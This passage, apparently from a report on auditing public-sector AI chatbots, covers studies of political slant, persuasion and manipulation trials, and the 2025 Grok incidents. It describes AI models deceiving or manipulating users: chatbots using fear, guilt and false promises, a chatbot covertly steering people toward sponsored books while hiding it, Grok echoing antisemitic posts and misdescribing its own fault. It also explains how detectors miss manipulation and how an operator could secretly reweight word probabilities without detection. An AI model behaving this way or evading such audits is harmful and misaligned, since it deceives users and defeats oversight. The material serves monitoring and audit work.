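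The last row of the table shows the effect of the researchers' remedy. They gave Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, extra training that rewarded balanced and helpful answers to about 1,000 prompts, and it then scored higher than every larger model they tested. A vendor would therefore struggle to argue that nothing can be done about this kind of slant. Adding an instruction to the system prompt worked less well. Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt made Claude models more balanced but reduced their helpfulness by about the same amount.

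The topics come from American and other Western politics, and each test was a single exchange. A government elsewhere would need its own pairs, and in a country with six parties it would have to decide which to pair. Phan and colleagues call covert bias "manipulation", but they did not measure its effect on readers.

### Testing Chinese models

Governments have been more willing to test foreign models than their own. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation included questions on politically sensitive subjects; iHLS, a security news site, reports that there were 190, asked in English and Chinese. CAISI checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading.

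DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese answers for DeepSeek V3.1. If each of the 190 questions counted once, that would be about 10 answers in English and 23 in Chinese. The claim in iHLS that DeepSeek's outputs "consistently" reflected party narratives is therefore too strong.

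CAISI later used a larger question set on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. For each question, CAISI listed talking points of the Chinese Communist Party and calculated the share that the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier DeepSeek results because the questions and talking points had changed.

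CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3. Those assessments cover subjects such as cyber capability and safeguards, so a ministry cannot assume that a new model has been checked for slant because CAISI has evaluated it.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service compared DeepSeek's answers across languages. It reported in February 2025 that the chatbot called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean but said it came from China when asked in Chinese. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported on five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, using ten indicators to assess their output. Some answers placed Taiwan under the rule of China's central government. Such examples show that a slant exists, but not how often it appears. The kimchi result would be stronger evidence of state influence if an American or Korean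 chatbot gave the same answer in both languages.

Auditors should look for more than refusals and false statements. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes Chinese models that gave shorter answers to sensitive questions, disputed their premises or left out key facts. It also cites research that found party slogans in DeepSeek's answers about culture and tourism, subjects that a list of political questions would not include.

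A model's origin does not reliably predict its answers. A report for the *Guided Intelligence* project of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese state's influence. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Researchers derived a second model from it, which answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". GSA's clause requires vendors to disclose changes made for a foreign government. This helps an agency decide what to ask, but the agency still has to test the product it will use.

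### The same questions for American models

CAISI also ran its test on American models. The DeepSeek evaluation included three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and the Kimi evaluation included GPT-5. Their results are needed to judge whether 12% was unusual.

But the questions measured agreement with the Chinese government. An American model could score perfectly and still repeat the US government's position on every dispute in which the United States has a stake. To test for that, CAISI would need a matching set of questions about topics on which US officials have made misleading claims. The results depend heavily on the questions. On Phan and colleagues' American topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 56.0% across the two kinds of consistency, almost the same as Gemini's 56.6%.

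Researchers outside government can choose their questions more freely. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed study of four models, measured how favourably each rated world leaders. DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, which a test using only Chinese talking points could not have revealed.

CAISI is also poorly placed to examine its own government, because it answers to the commerce secretary. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Those leaders could delay findings about America.gov in the same way.

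### Three meanings of neutral

Any test of slant compares a model's answers with some standard of neutrality. *Equal treatment* requires the model to handle both sides the same way. *Accuracy* requires it to follow the evidence, whichever side that helps. A third standard, the *public's midpoint*, requires its answers to match the views of the average citizen.

Suppose a ministry's chatbot checks 100 claims from each of two parties. Thirty of Party A's claims and 15 of Party B's are false. The chatbot corrects every false claim and accepts every true one. Polls show the public is evenly split on ten of Party A's false claims.

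| Standard | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment, as equal rates of correction | Slanted: it corrects Party A twice as often |
| Accuracy | Not slanted: it makes no mistakes |
| The public's midpoint | Slanted: it rejects ten claims that half the public believes |

This is the same base-rate problem as in Amsterdam's welfare checks. To correct both parties equally often, the chatbot would have to leave 15 of Party A's false claims uncorrected or "correct" 15 of Party B's true claims.

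Defenders of equal treatment can reply that it means applying the same standard of proof to every claim, even if the results differ. The chatbot passes under that definition, but someone still has to decide which claims the answer key marks as false. The auditor can cite sources for an unemployment figure, but many political claims mix a fact with a judgement about its cause.

An auditor can't use accuracy to judge a chatbot's position on whether the state should raise the pension age. The auditor can still test for equal treatment by comparing a speech in favour with a speech against. The auditor can also check whether the chatbot sits at the midpoint, but the result depends on whose midpoint is used. If 70% of voters oppose a higher pension age, a chatbot halfway between the two camps is well away from the average voter. Phan and colleagues trained their model towards the midpoint between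 a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and they concede that this is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on policy, as another possible reference. A standard based on public opinion also changes when opinion does, so an unchanged chatbot could pass one year and fail the next.

The American order requires both truth and neutrality but has no rule for when they conflict. Phan and colleagues cite research by Fulay and others, who found that training models to be truthful also made them lean left. A vendor that worked hard on truthfulness might therefore appear to violate neutrality, if the agency took neutrality to mean the political midpoint.

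Auditors could reach different verdicts on America.gov's chatbot depending on the day and the test they used. Its launch-day answer about the 2020 election would pass an accuracy test, but the next day it refused to answer. If it refused questions about Democrats and Republicans alike, a matched-prompt test that counted only refusals would score it as perfectly balanced, while a test with an answer key would record that it had stopped answering a factual question.

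## Persuasion trials: measuring manipulation

An auditor can test for political slant by comparing a chatbot's answers with one another or with an answer key. Manipulation also depends on the reader. Suppose a benefits chatbot tells a claimant that most people in her position don't appeal. If that is false, the chatbot has deceived her, though she may appeal anyway. A true statement may be useful information, but if the chatbot makes it only to claimants with strong cases, it may be steering them away from money they are owed. Nobody could tell that from this one reply.

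An auditor can measure a chatbot's effects on people with a *randomised trial*, which assigns people by chance to different versions of a conversation and compares what they then believe or do. Human or automated raters can read the transcripts to find unfair tactics, such as false promises or appeals to fear. An agency needs both methods because a trial can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without showing that it did so unfairly, while the tactics that raters find may have influenced nobody. Using both is especially important if the agency has to enforce a ban like the EU's, which covers technique as well as effect.

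### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and its university partners have run some of the largest persuasion trials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes a study in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

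Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. An auditor who showed volunteers only printed answers would therefore underestimate a chatbot's influence. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
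| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 for open-source models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second model raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A ministry or supplier that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need a leading model. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so an update can make a chatbot more persuasive without making the model larger.

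Greater persuasiveness often came with more false claims. An automated fact-checker examined 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

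In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. This suggests that false claims don't explain why a chatbot is persuasive, and they may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. An auditor who finds a persuasive chatbot that makes false statements should therefore also test a corrected version to see whether the effect disappears.

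### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compares AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. It reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

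| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. A government could use similar limits as a safeguard when its chatbot discusses contested subjects, although people who wanted a full answer would get less information.

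### Why complaints are weak evidence

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at recognising falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the other side had lied.

People also overlook steering when they make an actual choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot was told to push those books, 61.2% chose one. When it was also told to hide this, 40.7% still did, and only 14.6% of users reported any bias. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books made no statistically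 significant difference to their choices.

Chatbot users were also more satisfied than search users. A ministry's chatbot could therefore steer people towards one training provider and still get few complaints and good satisfaction scores. An auditor could compare the choices of chatbot users with those of people who saw a plain list of providers, and check the system prompt for an instruction to favour one.

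### Do paid participants exaggerate the effect?

Critics of persuasion trials can object that researchers paid participants for their attention. Conversations in the 2026 opinion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few citizens would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Participants might also have changed their ratings to please the researchers, but Hackenburg and colleagues have evidence against this.

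In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. People who had only humoured the researchers would probably not have kept a changed opinion for months. But the follow-up also supports the critics, since about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared.

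The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI could therefore influence what people did with real money, though the stakes were small. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

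The objection is probably right about broad political opinion, which people form over years and from many sources. It is weaker for a benefits chatbot, because a claimant who needs an answer has good reason to read it closely and may decide against an appeal that same day. If the deadline passes before the chatbot's influence fades, she may lose the chance to appeal.

An agency could run a trial in the live service instead of relying on paid participants. It could send some users to the existing chatbot and others to a page with the same facts in neutral language, then compare how many in each group appeal. The trial would be ethical only until the agency had good evidence that the chatbot was doing harm.

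### Trying and succeeding

Google DeepMind has measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it changes their minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model told to push a particular choice using manipulative tactics. Another group talked to a model told to push a choice without deceiving anyone or inventing information. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

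An automated rater searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The table gives one of the researchers' several measures of success, calculated from their counts: the share of people who were neutral or already leaned the intended way and whose view became stronger.

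| Subject | Model with orders to manipulate | Model with only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investments | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health supplements | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but was hardly more successful. An agency that only counted tactics would have expected a much larger difference in success. On health, the model with only a goal did worse than the cards. Some tactics may backfire, since conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change. But the model may have used those appeals mostly on people who were already resisting, so the correlation does not prove that the tactics failed.

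These success rates measure all persuasion, including accurate argument. To estimate how much of the effect comes from manipulation, an agency would have to compare the chatbot with a version that makes the same case without manipulative tactics. It would also need local participants, because results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

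Testing only whether a model tries to persuade costs less than measuring whether it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 four leading models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects. An auditor can replace human participants with a second language model, but this may distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues made this substitution, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model instructed to use them.

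AI companies have begun to run such tests themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for models with powerful manipulative capabilities, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the ways people could misuse a model. These tests measure what a model can do, but a watchdog also has to know how a ministry's chatbot behaves under the ministry's own instructions.

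### When most alarms are false

An agency that monitors a busy chatbot will probably use an automated rater. The one Akbulut and colleagues used matched expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, made up mostly of borderline cases, it matched human readers only 57% of the time.

The human readers were also an unreliable standard. On a small sample of the hard cases, the experts' agreement with the automated rater scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with lay readers scored slightly below zero. An agency should therefore publicly define each tactic, with examples, before it accuses a ministry of using it.

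Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if only 1 conversation in 1,000 were manipulative. Suppose it catches 95% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

The agency could reduce the false alarms in several ways. The table applies three of them to the same 100,000 conversations, using invented but plausible error rates.

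| Approach | Manipulative conversations found | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Original detector, used only on 2,000 conversations about appeals, 40 of them manipulative | 38 | 20 | 66% |
| Second check that confirms 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones | 86 | 50 | 63% |

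The second check keeps most of the detections only if it makes different mistakes from the detector. Another language model might misread the same sarcastic remark or blunt warning. Human readers are better, and at ten minutes per conversation they could read all 1,094 in about 180 hours. Restricting the search to appeals takes little work, but it misses 62 of the 100 manipulative conversations.

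An agency can also learn from the total number of alarms, even if most are false. If manipulative conversations became ten times as common, alarms would rise from 1,094 to about 1,940 per 100,000, an increase the agency could easily see. It would have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a cut in benefits that led more people to ask about penalties and deadlines, before examining what the ministry or supplier had changed.

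The total number of alarms is much less useful for estimating how common manipulation is. If the detector's false positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, harmless conversations alone would produce about 1,100 alarms, slightly more than the original total, so the agency could not tell from the total whether there were 100 manipulative conversations or none.

The agency would also struggle to find out how many cases the detector misses. In the original example, the nearly 99,000 conversations that the detector did not flag include only five manipulative ones, so staff could read 1,000 of them and probably find none. Staff could instead write manipulative conversations themselves, add them, and count how many the detector catches. With so many sources of error, an alarm should lead to a closer examination of the chatbot and never shut it down automatically.

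### Influence that trials and raters miss

A civil servant may use the same assistant every day for a year, but the British trials did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations on a subject accumulate. If a weekly conversation moved an official's view by half a point, and a tenth of the accumulated shift faded each week, the shift would level off at five points. A trial of a single conversation would have to detect half a point, and raters might see nothing unusual in any transcript. A longer trial would need a comparable group of officials who worked without the assistant for months, and a model update during the trial could change the results.

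Small effects also matter when a chatbot has many users. If it reduces the share of claimants who appeal from 6% to 5.5%, it changes the decision of only one person in 200, but that means 2,000 fewer appeals among 400,000 users. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 34,000 people in each group. Few laboratories could recruit that many, but a national benefits service could enroll them in a live trial within weeks. Influence that spreads when users talk to one another is harder to measure, because it also reaches people in the comparison group.

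*Selective omission* can mislead people without any false statements. A chatbot might explain how to repay a benefit debt but not mention that the claimant can dispute it. A fact-checker would find no errors, and omission is not among the eight tactics in the Google DeepMind study. Where the law specifies what claimants must be told, an auditor can list those facts and count how often the chatbot leaves them out. No such list exists for a briefing on whether to buy a new fighter jet, and any summary has to leave things out.

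Tailoring to one official is probably the hardest kind of manipulation to detect, because a trial needs many people and there may be only one defence minister. Personal information added little to persuasion in the 2025 study, but those models had only a participant's opinions and basic facts such as age and party. An assistant that had handled a minister's correspondence for a year would have much more information about what persuades her. An auditor could send the assistant the same question under the profiles of several invented ministers and look for differences in emphasis. Some differences would be legitimate, since a minister who trained as an economist needs less explanation of inflation. No trial could measure how the other differences affected the real minister.

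### Reading private conversations

Both the automated raters and the people who check them need access to transcripts. People tell a benefits chatbot about illness, debt and violence at home, and officials may use an assistant to test ideas they would never put in a memo. If they know an inspector might read these conversations, some will stop asking for help. Perhaps the agency should not read certain conversations, even if this means missing some manipulation.

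Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and measurements from the rest, but they could not share the other transcripts under UK AI Security Institute policy. The transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who also had records of how far each person's opinion moved could use them to train a more persuasive model. The institute's researchers had done this themselves in the 2025 study, where they trained the model that picked the best replies on 56,283 such conversations. An agency that stored chatbot logs together with users' later decisions would hold similar material and would have to protect it from theft and from its own government.

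A partial solution is to run the detector inside the ministry and send the agency only the number of alarms. Personal details would be removed from any conversation that staff must read. But a ministry that controlled the detector could falsify the count, so the agency would have to install the software itself and test it with planted conversations. The agency could also ask users for permission to read their logs, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Trained testers who pose as claimants avoid the privacy problem, but they can only find manipulation that the chatbot also uses on them.

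## Grok in 2025: catching a change in a system already in use

A persuasion trial takes weeks, but an operator can change a chatbot in minutes. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed abruptly at least three times in 2025. It replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, so the public could see each change.

### Three sudden changes

In February, Grok briefly refused to use sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. X users pointed out an instruction to ignore such sources. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

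On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. For a few hours the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, the bot gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

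xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company already reviewed prompt changes, but someone had got around the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to tighten the review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

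The July episode was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update added old instructions to Grok, which then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Its staff ran experiments on the instructions and blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, and to reply like a human. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to answer them.

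xAI says it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. That evening, Grok's account also credited "the millions of users on X" with helping to identify problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a retrospective account, says that nobody noticed the update when it went live, although the monitoring team promised in May should have been watching.

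### A public record without the crucial lines

xAI had begun publishing its prompts, but in July the published record was a poor guide to what the bot was running. In June, Musk had called one of Grok's answers about right-wing violence a "major fail" and added, "Working on it." The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that by 6 July xAI had completely rewritten the published prompts. A new line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well.

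xAI blamed other lines, including one about offending people, rather than the one that looked like the obvious cause. The software developer Simon Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Someone who checked that history on 8 July could have read every published instruction without finding that line.

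An agency therefore needs version records that the system creates automatically whenever its settings change. One tool for this is a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The server could send the agency a dated hash of the system prompt, the filters, the weights and the surrounding code, and the agency could compare it with the hash of the version it approved. In July, this could have alerted the agency minutes after the update.

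An operator could still send the hash of one file and run another. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proposes running the chatbot on special hardware that measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. Camargo acknowledges that this would prove only which instructions were in force. Someone would still have to read them and judge whether they were acceptable.

### Contracts and investigations

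In September 2025, two months after the antisemitic posts, xAI signed the federal contract that Hickok criticised, and America.gov now uses Grok. The European Commission asked X about the posts that same month, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

The Commission opened formal proceedings only after another failure. From 31 December, users got Grok to undress people, including children, in real photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January (The Decoder, *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*). The Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before releasing it in the EU (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* still treated the case as a test of enforcement.

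In March 2026, an Amsterdam court banned Grok from making such images in the Netherlands, with penalties of €100,000 a day, according to Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия*. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (Puri, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November, though their claims remain allegations.

Monitoring for sudden changes in Grok's answers might not have caught the image problem. X had added the editing feature in December, and the surge in images began when users started making a particular kind of request. Auditors could have tried those requests before the feature was released, or seen their number rising by monitoring the logs.

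### Asking the same questions every day

To monitor a live chatbot, an agency starts with a fixed set of questions. It asks each one several times in fresh conversations and stores the answers with the date and time. The set should include political questions, such as matched prompts, and factual questions with known answers. The set should also include ordinary questions about unrelated subjects, because the May fault appeared in a reply about baseball.

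The July fault would have been harder to trigger. The instructions made Grok imitate the post it was replying to, so a polite question in a new conversation might have produced a normal answer. The test set should therefore include conversations that begin with hostile or extremist messages.

The auditor also has to use the chatbot the way the public does. According to xAI, the July fault was in code around the bot and was independent of the underlying language model, so an auditor who tested that model through a different service might have found nothing wrong. The auditor should ask its questions from ordinary-looking accounts, so that the operator can't recognise it and give it better answers.

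Detection also depends on how often the agency tests. A single daily test at a random time has a two-in-three chance of falling within a 16-hour fault, but only a one-in-eight chance of falling within a three-hour one. An agency could ask a few questions every hour and the full set once a day.

### Separating a real shift from chance

A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether today's answers differ from the old ones by more than chance. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

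1. The auditor asks a few questions several times each, and later asks them again.
2. A separate model converts every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar values.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings of the old answers and those of the new answers, and calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, a program mixes the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
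5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a similarity as low as the real one, the test reports a change.

If the chatbot hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the old and new answers should be about as similar to each other as the shuffled groups are. If it has changed, the old and new answers will usually differ more than the shuffled groups do.

Kröger and Barkett ran the test on four models, using five questions in each experiment. They changed the system prompt in only some of the comparisons. The table shows the totals.

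| Change to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook, added to three models | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political controversy, added to three models | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian rewrite of Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The second row is the most interesting because the prompts instructed the models not to state their sympathies and the questions concerned general subjects such as economic inequality. But these prompts often gave the model a new character, which could have changed the tone of every answer. The one-line instruction of February 2025 would probably have had no effect on a question about inequality. The Grok result is also limited to one rewrite, which Kröger and Barkett repeatedly compared with the original.

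Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so their results do not show how well the method detects retraining or a change in the sources a chatbot searches. The test can also be too sensitive. They cite earlier research in which even typing errors in a system prompt produced detectable shifts. An alarm shows only that the answers changed, so staff must then check whether they became more slanted or merely sound different.

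Averaging can hide a narrow change. If an instruction affects one question in 200, it moves the average by only 1/200 of its effect on that question. The auditor can avoid this by testing each topic separately, but that creates more false alarms. With 20 topics, a daily test and a 5% threshold, the auditor would expect one false alarm a day if the chatbot never changed. Repeating the test with two new sets of answers after each alarm, and requiring a second alarm, would reduce this to about 18 a year.

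Comparing each day's answers with the previous day's would miss a slow change. If a chatbot's refusal rate on one topic rose steadily from 2% to 8% over 60 days, the daily increase would be only a tenth of a percentage point. The auditor should therefore also compare each day's answers with those of the version the agency approved.

### Comparing the live system with a stored copy

The auditor can get new answers from the approved version only if someone has kept a *reference copy* of it, which consists of its weights, system prompt, filters and settings. The auditor asks the live chatbot and the copy the same questions on the same day and uses the statistical test to compare the two sets of answers.

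This also helps the auditor separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the world. If a chatbot searches official websites, its answers about unemployment will change when the statistics office publishes new figures. The auditor can give the copy the same search results the live chatbot received. If the answers from both change, the new figures are the likely cause. If only the live chatbot's answers change, someone has probably altered the system.

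Many agencies could not keep a full copy of the approved version, because the supplier holds the weights. A contract could instead require the supplier to keep that version running for the auditor. This is a weaker safeguard than holding a copy, because a dishonest supplier could change both the approved version and the one in use at once. Storing answers from the approved version would make such a change harder to hide.

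### Tracing a shift to its cause

As with America.gov's sudden refusals, even a clear shift does not show which part of the system caused it. The operator could have changed the prompt, the filters or the model, or adjusted the model's word probabilities while it was generating an answer. Camargo calls this difficulty in finding the cause the *inference attribution problem*. "Inference" is the technical term for running a trained model.

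He proves that outputs alone cannot always settle the question. Suppose that partway through an answer about a new regulation, a model gives "protection" a 30% chance of being the next word and "cost" a 70% chance. The operator's software multiplies the first probability by 7/3 and the second by 3/7, which swaps the two. A second model, trained differently, gives "protection" 70% and "cost" 30% without any adjustment. An auditor who sees only the finished text can't tell the two systems apart.

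The general proof works the same way. If *P*(*w*) is the model's probability for a word *w* and *Q*(*w*) is the probability the operator wants, the software multiplies by their ratio:

P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

This works for any target, as long as the original model assigns some probability to every word the target uses. In practice, imitating another model perfectly would require knowing its probabilities at every step of every answer, so a real adjustment may leave traces. Camargo mentions response times and word probabilities as possible clues. His paper reports no experiments and does not claim that any major company secretly adjusts its chatbot this way.

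Grok provided a simpler example of one output with two causes. On X, it called itself "MechaHitler" under the old instructions. A week later, xAI said that the new Grok 4 model had also used the name because, when users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the joke (Willison, 2025). Deleting the old instructions would not have stopped Grok 4 from doing this.

The chatbot's own explanation is not good evidence either. On the evening of 8 July, Grok described its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. xAI later said the fault was independent of the model.

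Several parts of a system can also contribute to a change at once. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could explain the July posts, because a similar edit would not make other companies' models express Nazi views. An auditor could test this by giving several models the same instructions and posts. If only Grok produced antisemitic replies, its training probably contributed along with the instructions.

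With enough access, an auditor can isolate a cause by changing one part of the reference copy at a time and repeating the questions. Different causes call for different records:

| Possible cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Retraining or a switch of model | Hashes of the weights, and a comparison of the old and new weights with the same prompt |
| System prompt | Dated copies, and a run of the reference copy with the new prompt |
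| Search results | The pages the chatbot retrieved for each answer |
| Filter | The text before and after filtering |
| Adjustment during generation | The server's code and settings, and the word probabilities before and after the adjustment |

These records still do not show what anyone intended. In February, xAI said the employee thought the change would help. In May it gave no motive, and in July it described the return of the old instructions as unintended. Musk's complaint in June shows he wanted different political answers, but not that he or anyone else wanted praise for Hitler. To judge intent, an auditor would need to know who made and approved each edit, what they wrote to colleagues and what their tests showed before release. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *EU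 orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. An agency should be able to issue such an order on the first day of an investigation, before routine deletion removes the evidence.

### A slight change that the public never sees

Grok's failures were crude, and millions of people could see them. Suppose a benefits office gives its caseworkers an AI assistant, and someone adds a line to its system prompt telling it not to mention hardship payments unless the caseworker asks about them. Every answer is still accurate and polite, but the share of answers about debt that mention the payments falls from 60% to 50%. Caseworkers do not see one another's answers, and confidentiality rules stop them from posting any online.

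By the sample-size formula used for refusal rates, the auditor needs about 385 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. At 20 questions about debt a day, collecting 385 answers from the live assistant would take almost three weeks. With a reference copy, the auditor could gather both sets in an afternoon, but would first have to decide to count mentions of hardship payments. Reading the system prompt would reveal the line immediately, unless the supplier had produced the same behaviour through training or through a filter that deletes the sentence from answers.

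The instruction could also apply only to one regional office, or only in the last month of the budget year. The auditor's test accounts might then never receive an altered answer. The auditor could instead take real questions from the logs, remove the personal details, put them to the reference copy and compare its answers with those the caseworkers received. This comparison covers the people and dates that the change affected, but it requires complete logs, which the office or its supplier usually controls. A small office may also ask too few questions about debt in a month for the auditor to distinguish a 10-point drop from chance.

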